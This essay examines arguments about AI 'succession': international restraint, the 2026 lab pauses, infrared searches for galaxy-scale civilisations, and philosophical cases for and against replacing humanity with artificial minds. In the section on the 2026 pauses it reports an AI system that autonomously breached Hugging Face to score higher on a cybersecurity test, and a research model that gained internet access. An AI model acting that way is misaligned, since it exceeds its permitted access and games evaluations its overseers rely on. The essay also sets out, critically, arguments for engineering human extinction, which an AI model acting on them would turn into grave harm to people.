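Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the kind of agreement that Sutton's argument implies is impossible. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Verification is central to the plan because the two countries don't trust each other. They might never sign it, but the reason would be failed diplomacy rather than anything about how intelligence works.

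"Eventually" is also a much weaker claim than "within decades". If the chance of an AI takeover were 1% a year, it would reach 63% over a century and 99.996% over a thousand years. But if an agreement strong enough to rule out a takeover for good also had a 1% chance each year, it would be just as likely to come first. So even "eventually" is only a safe prediction if nothing can permanently rule out a takeover before it happens.

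In Singapore, Sutton suggested that superintelligent agents would take several decades, whereas Musk expects AI to outsmart all of humanity in about five years. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2040*, believes that people can't stop superintelligence but could delay it until 2040 so that the world is ready. Someone who accepts that superintelligence is coming can therefore still try to prevent succession by using the extra years to work out how people could stay in control.

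### Precedents for restraint

The history of human cloning disproves the idea that people always build whatever they can. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and reported cloning monkeys in 2018, yet nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned human baby. Dozens of countries forbid human reproductive cloning, and they have done so without a world government. But a cloned child would bring its makers no military advantage and little profit, and most cloned embryos die, so there was never much temptation to make one. A superintelligence that obeyed its owners would be worth far more to them.

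Weapons are a closer comparison, and Hendrycks points to the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological arms. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons was less successful. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret programme for years, which was easier to do because the convention had no inspections.

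In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap their intermediate-range missiles. They let each other's inspectors in and destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, but the treaty collapsed in 2019. Anthropic has cited agreements of this kind as a loose model for a global mechanism to slow or pause AI, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. The company said all the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove they had slowed. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician, told the magazine he didn't think Anthropic genuinely wanted to slow down.

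AI is harder to control than missiles in that anyone with a copy of a model can make more copies at almost no cost. But the largest training runs need data centres that use as much electricity as a city, and these are difficult to hide, which makes control easier. The missile treaty lasted about three decades, which is a long time for an arms agreement, but it does not show that controls on AI could prevent succession forever.

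### The pauses of 2026

AI companies have recently shown that they can stop, at least briefly. In the summer of 2026 an AI system acting autonomously breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said the industry might have to "pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to protect itself.

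In an open letter in July, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, and the company backed it in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given level of capability arrive in a country or in the world. It suggests that American regulation might have to come before an international deal.

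OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had stopped again, pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model.

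The AI Futures Project modelled this six-week delay in a December 2026 response to Amodei, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. On that estimate, Anthropic has to wait 14 to 21 days to postpone them by one day. Such a small effect isn't surprising, because Amodei said Anthropic's smaller-scale research would continue, and the company's decision doesn't bind its competitors.

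These pauses refute the claim that competition makes stopping impossible, but they were short, and each company acted alone. Axios compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that they all slow down rather than all race, but each does better by racing, whatever the others do. A pause by one company does not change those incentives. An agreement could change them if inspectors could catch cheating and the penalties outweighed the gains from racing.

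In early September, after companies had made some temporary slowdowns, former OpenAI employee Steven Adler told Fortune (2026) that these were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions. Nobody has tried that yet. If the AI Futures Project is right about Anthropic's delay, one company can do little alone, but a joint halt by every leading developer would presumably achieve much more.

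### Looking for successors in the sky

Sutton thinks succession matters far beyond the Earth. He told Patel that designed beings are one of the "four great stages of the universe", after stars, planets and life. The sequence fits the Earth's history, but one stage doesn't reliably lead to the next, since the solar system has eight planets and scientists know of life on only one. If life usually led to superintelligent machines, and these usually harvested the energy of the stars, astronomers should be able to see the results in other galaxies.

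A Type III civilisation could hide its galaxy's starlight but not its own waste heat. Equipment at about room temperature radiates most strongly at infrared wavelengths of around 10 micrometres. In 2015 Roger Griffith, Jason Wright and colleagues at Pennsylvania State University searched about 100,000 galaxies for suspiciously large amounts of infrared, using data from WISE, a NASA satellite that had mapped the whole sky at four wavelengths between 3.4 and 22 micrometres. They checked the reddest galaxies by eye to remove errors.

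None of the galaxies was turning more than 85% of its starlight into waste heat. Fifty were bright enough in the infrared that the figure could exceed 50%, but dust heated by young stars can produce the same glow. Later that year the astronomer Michael Garrett compared the infrared and radio emissions of about 90 of the most suspicious galaxies and found that most matched ordinary star formation.

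If three in every 100,000 galaxies contained a civilisation using more than 85% of its galaxy's light, a search of this size would have had only a 5% chance of finding none. Such civilisations are therefore probably rarer than one in 33,000 galaxies. The limit for civilisations that use at least half of their galaxy's light is weaker, at one in 2,000 galaxies, which assumes that all fifty of the brightest galaxies contain one.

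Other astronomers have looked for Dyson spheres around single stars. In 2024 a team called Project Hephaistos reported a search of about five million stars in the Milky Way. Seven of them, all small red dwarfs, gave off more infrared than the team could easily explain. Another group soon found radio sources close to three of the seven, which suggested that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra infrared. Sharper radio images in 2025 traced one of these sources to a galaxy with an active black hole. Nobody has confirmed a Dyson sphere around any of the seven.

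These results count against the idea that the universe regularly produces machines that consume whole galaxies. A lack of time is unlikely to explain their absence, because machines spreading at 1% of the speed of light could cross a galaxy like the Milky Way in about ten million years, and most large galaxies are around a thousand times older.

The searches can't show why astronomers see no such civilisations. Life may hardly ever begin or hardly ever become intelligent, and in either case astronomers can't learn from an empty sky what intelligent species do once they exist. The empty sky also isn't good evidence that AI destroys its makers, because an AI that killed its makers and then spread across its galaxy would give off as much heat as one that had brought them along.

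Successors could also exist without being detected. A civilisation that used a tenth of its galaxy's light would not have stood out in the 2015 survey. Nor would one whose machines ran at 30 K, because they would radiate mostly at about 100 micrometres, far outside the range of WISE. And AI could take over a planet without using more energy than its inhabitants did before. If that happened on Earth, none of these searches would detect it from another star.

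## The moral argument for a better successor

Even if Sutton's forecast is correct, that doesn't make succession good. Others have argued that succession would be good, provided the successors were better than humans in the right ways.

One way to test this claim is to imagine a button that peacefully replaces humanity. After someone presses it, no more humans are born, but everyone now alive lives a long and comfortable life. As people die, machines use their land and energy to run artificial minds happier and wiser than any human has been. Whether anyone should press the button may depend on whether people agreed to be replaced, how certain they are that the new minds are conscious, and whether humans could have survived alongside them.

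### Shiller's case for replacement

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argued for doing roughly what the button does. His premises are these:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human shortcomings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
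3. Land, energy and raw materials are limited, and could support much better lives if people spent them on artificial minds.
4. If people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should, even if this changes who will exist.
5. Humanity could die out without much cost to the people now alive.

Shiller concludes that once such minds are possible, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have artificial companions. He claims that this is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but not that anyone has a duty to bring it about.

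The argument's main moral claim is its fourth premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He defends it by starting from the common belief that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for a small gain today. It is surprisingly hard to explain why. A climate policy affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a century or two it will have changed who exists. The people living in the damaged climate would never have been born under a cleaner policy. If their lives are still worth living, the damaging policy hasn't made any of them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

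Shiller argues that if wrecking the climate is wrong anyway, it is wrong because it leads to worse lives when there could have been better ones. But then there must be a reason to choose better lives over worse ones, whoever lives them. He adds that nearly every large policy helps some future people and harms others, so hardly any policy would be permissible if only the harms counted.

This shows that future benefits deserve some weight, but not how much. Someone can think it wrong to poison a river without thinking they must spend their savings on making it cleaner than they found it. Shiller answers that a river has a starting condition, whereas the far future depends so heavily on present choices that it has no natural course. That may be true of who will exist in the year 3000, but it's less convincing about whether there will be any humans, because humanity's survival seems a good starting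 point.

People now alive may also lose more than Shiller allows. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they knew that humanity was about to end, even if their own lives would be no shorter. People teach, plant forests and search for a cure for cancer with future generations in mind. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that artificial beings could supply this "collective afterlife". They could carry on the teaching and might enjoy the forests, but they wouldn't need a cure for cancer, and a grandparent might not regard them as family.

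Artificial minds don't yet use limited resources more efficiently than people do. On Sharma's estimates, the world's entire energy supply could run only about a quarter as many brain-equivalents on today's hardware as there are people alive. Better hardware could reverse that. But Shiller was writing about a single planet, and the people with cosmic visions want the energy of the stars. The Sun puts out about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so a civilisation that had captured most of it would gain almost nothing by taking humanity's share too. Limited resources therefore become a weaker reason to replace people as the successors' prospects grow.

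A strict maximiser of well-being would still take that share, since it could support billions of happier minds. Shiller is less strict. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by arguing that artificial minds could be more varied than people, but he also allows that a "token number" of humans might live on in small communities.

Shiller considers two other objections. The first is that imperfections make life meaningful. He answers that designers could give artificial minds whatever imperfections were good for them, and that humans are unlikely to have ended up with the ideal amount of misery by chance. The second is that medicine and genetic engineering might perfect humans instead. He expects it to be easier to build good minds from scratch than to repair human ones, and points out that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space.

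In a footnote, Shiller describes a stronger thesis, that people should eradicate all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures too, which would end the suffering of wild animals. He considers this about equally plausible. Many readers will think the argument has gone wrong, and Shiller invites them to find the error. He accepts that sceptics may read his paper as a *reductio*, an argument whose unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one premise is false. They could deny that people can make conscious machines or know that they have, deny that anything could replace what is valuable about humans, or deny that people owe much to future generations.

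### Faggella's worthy successor

Faggella wants AI developers to aim for a mind so powerful and wise that people would gladly let it "determine the future path of life itself", according to a Wired article that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. He says such a successor must have both consciousness and autopoiesis. In biology, autopoiesis is the way a living thing continually rebuilds itself, but Faggella uses the term more loosely for the capacity to keep developing new powers and new kinds of experience. Intelligence alone isn't enough by this standard, so a chess program wouldn't qualify even if it became a million times stronger.

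Faggella often argues from a metaphor. In a talk described in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), he compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, and have forms of bliss that humans can't imagine, he thinks people should let it. But a torch can light another and keep burning, so the metaphor is a reason to create conscious machines, but a reason to press the button only if humans and machines can't both survive.

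Shiller and Faggella mean different things by "better". Shiller's artificial minds have good lives by familiar standards, since they are healthy, loving and good-humoured. Faggella expects most of the value in the universe to be of kinds nobody has discovered. He may be right, since humans could be missing kinds of value just as mice miss the value of music. But this makes his test hard to apply, because people must recognise a mind whose judgement they would gladly prefer to their own, and they can't check its judgement about things they don't understand. Patients trust surgeons whose methods they can't follow, but only because they can see how many other patients recovered. A successor that pursued unfamiliar values would have no such record, so people couldn't tell it from a fraud clever enough to sound just as wise.

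Besides having a better life than a human, an AI might have higher moral standing. Eric Schwitzgebel's *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes several theories that imply this. If moral standing depends on the capacity for pleasure, a machine capable of vastly more pleasure than a person would count for more. The same would be true of a machine with a far greater capacity to reason, if standing depends on that. Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets so much happiness from everything it consumes that a utilitarian would have to give it everyone else's share. He meant this as an objection to utilitarianism, and anyone who wants machines to replace people because the machines would be happier has to answer it.

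Wisdom might not require a separate successor. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, proposed in an interview with Faggella that the successor could be a wiser civilisation, in which AI helps people think more clearly and work out what is good. That would achieve part of what Faggella hopes for without replacing humanity.

### Page, Musk and the word "speciesist"

The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, on the model of "racism", for prejudice against other animals. Larry Page extended it to prejudice against machines. When he argued with Musk that digital life was the natural and desirable next step, he reportedly called Musk a speciesist for putting humans first.

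*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), is the fullest account of the quarrel. They interviewed more than 80 people, including two who had been at the party, and dated the quarrel to July 2015. Page and Musk argued in California's Napa Valley while other guests gathered to listen. Page predicted that humans would merge with intelligent machines, and that one day many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk replied that the machines would then destroy humanity.

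Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk places the quarrel at a party two years earlier. In *The control key* (2023), an excerpt published in Time, Page asks why consciousness in a machine wouldn't be just as valuable as consciousness in a person. Musk's answer became the headline of a Fox Business article, *'I f----ing like humanity, dude'*. Musk told the story under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI, and dated it to 2015. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes him as testifying that OpenAI exists "because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". That explanation suited his case that OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. None of these accounts includes Page's own version.

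Page's question was a good one, but even if both kinds of consciousness are equally valuable, that wouldn't justify replacing one with the other. A neighbour's child is just as valuable as one's own, but that doesn't make it fine to swap them. Winning a competition for resources also doesn't make an intelligence morally the best.

### Loyalty to humans

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, defended Musk's side of the argument in "The Human Prejudice", a posthumous essay published in 2006. Williams denied that the universe has a point of view from which humans are important or unimportant. He thought humans are important to one another, and he saw nothing irrational in helping someone because they are a human being. He imagined benevolent, far-sighted aliens who learn all about humanity and decide that things would go better without it. Williams thought the only question left would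 then be "Which side are you on?"

*It's OK to be biased towards humans*, an online essay about Sutton's views, makes the same point more bluntly, saying that if refusing to give way to a superior AI is selfish, "then let us be selfish".

The philosopher Peter Singer, who popularized the term "speciesism", replied that in wars and ethnic conflicts, people ask which side someone is on to make doubt look like treason. The question replaces an argument about what is right with a demand for loyalty. White supremacists have demanded the same loyalty, and preferring their own kind didn't justify their conduct.

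Williams had already tried to rebut this comparison with racism. He observed that racists seldom offer "he's white" as a complete reason, and usually add falsehoods about other races' intelligence or honesty. People who put humans first don't need such falsehoods. But this difference doesn't defeat the comparison, because a racist with no false beliefs would still be wrong to treat people badly.

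Loyalty is a fairly good defence of refusing to press the button. Parents may feed their own children before anyone else's, but they may not steal another family's food to do it. Someone who refuses to press the button takes nothing from anybody. The happier minds don't exist yet and never will if nobody presses it, so there is nobody to discriminate against, just as parents don't wrong the children they decide not to have. Loyalty would be a poor defence of mistreating conscious machines that already existed, and in that case the comparison with racism is persuasive.

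*Why I am not a successionist* defends a narrower loyalty, to one's descendants. Apes evolved into humans, and humans may evolve into something else. The essay contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas' goodness doesn't make this an acceptable deal for the chimpanzees. The story closely resembles the button case, but it assumes that AI is like the llamas. Sutton and Moravec regard AI as humanity's offspring, and an AI that had learnt its language, jokes and moral ideas from people would have a better claim to be called offspring than the llamas would.

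### Keeping what already has value

The argument from loyalty relies on the fact that humans are "us". The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen offered a different argument, which an impartial outsider could accept. His 2011 paper "Rescuing Conservatism" argues that people have reason to keep a valuable thing even when they could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who would exchange a painting for any slightly finer one doesn't love the painting, only the amount of beauty it contains. Shiller's argument treats human lives in much the same way, as valuable for the well-being they contain.

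Cohen described a bias in favor of existing things, which a large enough improvement could outweigh. If existing things count double, for example, a replacement that is 50% better isn't good enough, but one that is ten times better is. So a defender of the button can accept everything Cohen wrote and reply that the new minds would be better by a huge margin. Cohen didn't say how much better a replacement must be, so his argument can't refute this reply.

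Defenders of the button might also say that pressing it would conserve as many individuals as doing nothing, since everyone now alive will be dead in about 120 years either way. That is true, but people value more than individuals. Cohen wanted to preserve the character of his Oxford college, whose members come and go. The button would end families, languages and religions that have lasted for many generations. Shiller's token communities would save the species but little of this, because a few villages couldn't keep 7,000 languages alive.

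Cohen's argument also raises a problem for Shiller's successors. If engineers kept inventing better minds, then under Shiller's principle each generation should make way for the next as soon as it could do so without much sacrifice. If new designs arrived every few months, hardly any mind would have time to enjoy the excellent life that justified creating it. A bias towards what already exists would justify keeping some minds instead of replacing them.

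Some philosophers reject replacing humanity even with a better successor. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational, and that people should therefore preserve humanity. An AI with the same traits would presumably have the same value. But if that value is absolute, it can't be added up, so replacing humans with AIs would not increase a total. For the same reason, a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two who are equally valuable.

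### Valuable to whom?

Sigal Samuel, who wrote the Vox article, questions whether a successor could be "more valuable" at all. She argues that value is always value *to* someone, and that humans are valuable to themselves.

This could mean that nothing matters unless it matters to somebody. Shiller can agree, because the lives of his artificial minds would matter to them. They would probably also be glad that someone had pressed the button.

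Samuel's point is a stronger objection to Shiller's argument if it means that a choice's value depends only on the people who exist when it is made. On that reading, nobody benefits from pressing the button, because the minds who would benefit don't exist yet. But the same reasoning would excuse wrecking the climate for people who aren't born yet. It would even excuse pressing a button that created a population of miserable minds after the last human had died, if nobody now alive cared.

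A more moderate position avoids this. Many people think there are strong reasons not to create miserable lives but no comparable reasons to create happy ones. They would condemn pressing the misery button but feel no need to press the other. Shiller replies that this asymmetry would make it seem wrong to have any more children, because any large population will include some people whose lives go badly, and if the happy lives count for nothing, nothing offsets the bad ones. Philosophers have argued about this for half a century without agreeing, and a case for ending humanity shouldn't depend on one side being right.

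Samuel objects to judging people from an imaginary viewpoint outside humanity, but she isn't asking for humanity to stay as it is. Someone could share her objection and still decide, for human reasons, to welcome some very unusual descendants. She criticises what she sees as the usual "pro-human" response, including Pope Leo's, for valuing humans only as they currently are, and points out that farming changed the human jaw long before anyone thought of brain implants.

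### Replacement without consent

Shiller's proposal excludes force, but the button as described works on everybody. Pressing it without permission would sterilise 8.3 billion people. In the mid-1970s, India's government sterilised millions of people, many of them under coercion, hoping to reduce poverty. Hardly anyone now thinks that this aim excused forced sterilisation, and creating a happier population of machines wouldn't excuse it either.

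People who are sympathetic to AI successors often agree that people alive today have a moral claim too. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that a consistent utilitarian has no inherent preference for biological humans over equally sentient AIs, but still calls human extinction terrible for the people alive when it happens. The peaceful button would harm them less than a massacre would, but they would still lose their future children and grandchildren.

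The best answer is that unanimous consent is an impossible standard. Nobody voted on the Industrial Revolution, which transformed life for everyone born since, and no generation can ask the next one for permission. If everyone had a veto, nothing important would ever happen. This is a fair point about ordinary change. But the Industrial Revolution didn't stop people from having children, and later generations can undo most of what earlier ones did, or at least object to it. Pressing the button would leave no later generations of humans to do either.

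If the button affected only volunteers and 99% of people pressed it, the remaining 1% would number 83 million, about the population of Germany, and they could go on having children indefinitely. So a voluntary button would almost never end humanity. It would leave a smaller human population coexisting with artificial minds.

This is awkward for Shiller, who wants humanity to engineer its own extinction but accepts that people may have a right to choose what kind of children to have. If even a small group uses that right to have biological children, humanity will not go extinct. He could settle for a world in which most people choose artificial children, but few of the objections to replacement would apply to that world.

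### Whether the successor would feel anything

The new minds described so far are happier than humans, so they must feel something. If the new minds felt nothing, pressing the button would end human experience and put nothing in its place. Shiller's argument would then fail completely, because there would be no better lives. Tegmark regards a future full of intelligence without consciousness as the worst case, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0* he calls such a universe a "waste of space".

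A few versions of the argument might survive. Matthew Barnett notes in *A reflection on the posts I have written* that preference utilitarians, who want as many preferences as possible to come true, could give weight to an AI's preferences even if its inner states differed from those of living things. Theories that base moral standing on reason could also give such an AI moral weight. But it is strange to make sacrifices for a preference that nobody feels. A thermostat set to 20 °C acts to bring the room to that temperature, but nobody has a moral duty to help it. Defenders of unfelt preferences have to explain why a more sophisticated machine would be different.

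Scientists have no test that could settle whether a machine is conscious. To study consciousness in humans, they compare brain activity when people report seeing something and when they don't. Reports are much weaker evidence in an AI, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any, and its developers can train it to affirm or deny them.

The leading theories of consciousness also disagree about whether machines could be conscious. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain broadcasts its information to many specialised systems at once, and a computer program could in principle do the same. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of causes and effects in the hardware, and ordinary computer chips have almost none of this structure, whatever program they run. The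 same AI could therefore be conscious on one theory and not on the other. A test of the two theories on 256 people, published in 2025, found that some of each theory's predictions were wrong.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that computation isn't enough for consciousness, which depends on being a living organism. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on current trajectories, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical response, calls his argument probably the most developed case for such a view.

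Some people who share this outlook point to autopoiesis as what machines lack. Schwitzgebel replies in *Minimal Autopoiesis in an AI System* that he doesn't see why consciousness should require it, and that engineers could design ordinary AI systems to maintain and rebuild themselves. If he is right, an AI could pass Faggella's test of autopoiesis without anyone learning whether it passed the test of consciousness.

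Barnett argues that people who think consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of, can't be confident that very advanced AIs would lack a rich inner life. That seems right, and it is a good reason to treat such systems carefully. But while a modest chance that a machine can suffer is enough to make cruelty to it wrong, replacing humanity with machines would need a much stronger justification than a modest chance that they can feel.

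Faggella accepts that consciousness is essential, and his interview *Martin Rees* is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". Rees, a British cosmologist, believes that humanity is a stepping stone to minds that will design their own successors, and that squandering that future would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species. Consciousness is the right condition to impose, but nobody can tell whether it is time to step aside without a way of checking for it. Anyone who takes Faggella's criteria seriously therefore has a reason to hold off on building a successor until the science improves.

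Musk has been less consistent. In his argument with Page, he called human consciousness a precious flicker of light that people shouldn't allow to go out. When SpaceX took over his AI company, xAI, in February 2026, he wrote about making "a sentient sun" and extending the light of consciousness to the stars, without explaining what would make it sentient. His October post about the bootloader mentions only superintelligence. If machines that felt nothing spread across the galaxy after the last human had died, they would meet that post's condition for success, even though the human consciousness he had defended would no longer exist.

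Suppose pressing the button would make the world 100 times better if the new minds were conscious, and worth nothing if they weren't. Someone who cared only about expected value would press it even if the chance of consciousness was 2%, because 2% of 100 is 2, twice the value of keeping humanity. But they should also consider waiting. If the new minds would last a million years, a century's delay would shorten that time by 0.01%. Even with 90% confidence that the minds were conscious, a century of research that could remove the other 10% of doubt would be well worth the delay. The main risk of waiting is that humanity might destroy itself first. If that risk were 0.1% a year, it would add up to nearly 10% over a century and roughly cancel the benefit.

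If humans could survive alongside the new minds, people could create them without taking this gamble. If the minds turned out to feel nothing, humanity would lose some land and electricity but keep its own future. This assumes that the minds would leave humans alone, which depends on power rather than on how happy or wise the minds are.

In the opposite case, humanity is doomed whatever anyone does, perhaps because of an incurable virus. Refusing to press the button would then save no languages or families and protect nobody's chance of having grandchildren. Lavazza and Vilaça think a successor might be worth considering in that situation, and *Why I am not a successionist* also accepts building one if extinction is nearly inevitable. Even a small chance that the new minds were conscious would then be a reason to press the button, as long as they were unlikely to be miserable.

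## Arguments from the number of possible future lives

Shiller argued for artificial minds because their lives could be better than human ones. A more influential argument is based on the number of possible future lives. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, estimated how many people could live among the nearby galaxies and what humanity loses by getting there late. He concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though the figures are so large that they seem to justify building AI as fast as possible.

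### From stars to lives

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) considers only the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. Bostrom roughly estimated that it contains ten trillion (10¹³) stars. A civilisation that used them all would be far beyond Type III on the Kardashev scale. He borrowed an estimate that computers built around a star with advanced nanotechnology could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and used a figure of about 10¹⁷ for the human brain. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10²⁵ simulated people per star.

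The figure for a star depends on the star's energy output and the efficiency of the computers it powers. If the star is as bright as the Sun, which puts out 3.8×10²⁶ watts, the computers would have to perform about 2.6×10¹⁵ operations per joule. That is roughly 2,600 times what Sharma assumes for present hardware and five times his central estimate for the brain. At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows this as long as each operation erases fewer than about 130,000 bits.

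For readers who don't want to count software, Bostrom also supposed that an average star could support ten billion biological humans.

| | Digital people | Biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Per star | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁰ |
| In the supercluster at any one time | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Possible lives lost per second of delay | about 10²⁹ | over 10¹³ |

The last row assumes that each life lasts about a century. The digital total is a quadrillion times the biological one, so almost all of these lives would not count if digital minds feel nothing. But doubt about their consciousness makes little difference to the expected number of lives, which is the number multiplied by the probability that it is right. With only a 1% chance that digital minds can have experiences, the expected number is still 10³⁶, ten trillion times the biological figure. People who reason this way will care mostly about digital minds,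 even if they think digital minds probably can't have experiences.

### What a year's delay costs

Bostrom explained that delay loses only a tiny share of the future that extinction would lose entirely. This was his objection to an argument he had set out himself, for hurrying because every second of delay loses 10²⁹ possible lives.

Suppose the stars' resources last T years, and humanity has a probability P of surviving to use them. The expected value of the future is then proportional to P × T. If waiting t years raises the probability of survival by Δ, the value becomes proportional to (P + Δ) × (T − t). When t is very small compared with T, waiting is better if

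Δ / P > t / T

If the resources last a billion years, a year's delay loses one billionth of their value, so the delay is worthwhile whenever it lowers existential risk by more than one in a billion. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would justify waiting ten million years. The number of lives per star doesn't affect this comparison because it multiplies the value of both options, so an estimate of 10³⁸ future people gives no more reason to hurry than an estimate of 10²³.

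Bostrom advised utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, to "minimize existential risk". He thought the advice also applied to many other moral views, provided they add up welfare across people and don't heavily discount the future.

Waiting can also be dangerous, so this argument doesn't always favour delay. Suppose humanity needs superintelligence to settle the stars, launching it today would carry a 20% risk of extinction, and safety research reduces that risk by a tenth every year. If nothing else threatened humanity, the best time to launch would be about 160 years from now, when another year of research would lower the risk by only one in a billion. But suppose other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carried a 0.1% risk of extinction every year until a successful launch removed them. The best delay would then be 29 years, even though launching would still carry a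 risk of nearly 1%. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly suggests that it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent, though it calls any such estimate very speculative.

The strongest argument for speed is that it might improve safety. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that faster growth shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology, and that richer societies will sacrifice more for safety. But their result applies to growth that speeds up every sector equally, so it doesn't support speeding up AI while research on controlling it continues at the old pace.

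Faster progress could be bad even if it happens in every field, as the philosopher Toby Ord shows in Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024). If humanity has four centuries left and life keeps improving, the centuries might be worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, or 10 in total. If progress jumps ahead by a century and humanity still ends on the same date, perhaps because of an asteroid, they are worth 2, 3, 4 and 5, or 14. But if humanity ends because it eventually invents something that destroys it, the jump also brings the end forward by a century, leaving only 2, 3 and 4, or 9. The value of faster progress therefore depends on which kind of ending is more likely, which Ord doesn't claim to know.

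### Counting only people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence that cured ageing might save most of them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) reasons from the interests of people now alive and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

His simplest calculation gives people an average of 40 more years without superintelligence. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. If launching it kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

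(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97%.

That compares launching now with never launching. When people can wait for safer AI, Bostrom's models justify more caution, but much less than his argument from 2003. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth every year, his formula gives a best delay of about eight months, compared with the 29 or 160 years calculated above. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is a little over nine years. In both cases, people would launch when the risk of killing everyone was about 19%. Under the same formula, someone who expected to live ten more years should accept a 48% risk, while someone who expected to live another seventy should wait until the risk had fallen to 11%.

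Bostrom thinks safety research would go fastest once researchers had the finished system to study. For him, the practical implication is to reach the capability quickly, then pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could drive the work underground or into the military.

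The mathematician Olle Häggström read Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper objected that its calculation leaves out much of what living people care about, such as their children's happiness and the survival of the world. Bostrom agreed that people care about these things, and said that he wouldn't endorse the paper's moral stance all things considered. He had also planned to work out the best timing for reducing existential risk, but set that aside for future work. In his note introducing the paper online, he wrote that this work "might never get done".

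The two papers are consistent because they address different questions. Bostrom already wrote in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people should put more weight on speed, since those people must live long enough to benefit. Someone who cites trillions of future lives as a reason to hurry combines a premise from the first paper with a conclusion from the second.

### Longtermism and Thorstad's reply

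Bostrom's 2003 argument helped give rise to longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live in it. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill have defended a strong version, claiming that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. The main premises behind this claim are that future people matter as much as present ones, that there may be vastly more of them, and that people today can predictably improve their prospects.

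The last premise is the hardest to defend. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent. Nobody can trace such effects over centuries. Preventing extinction seems to be an exception, because extinction is permanent. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that early searches for dangerous asteroids cost 14 cents per expected life saved, compared with about $5,000 per life saved with malaria nets.

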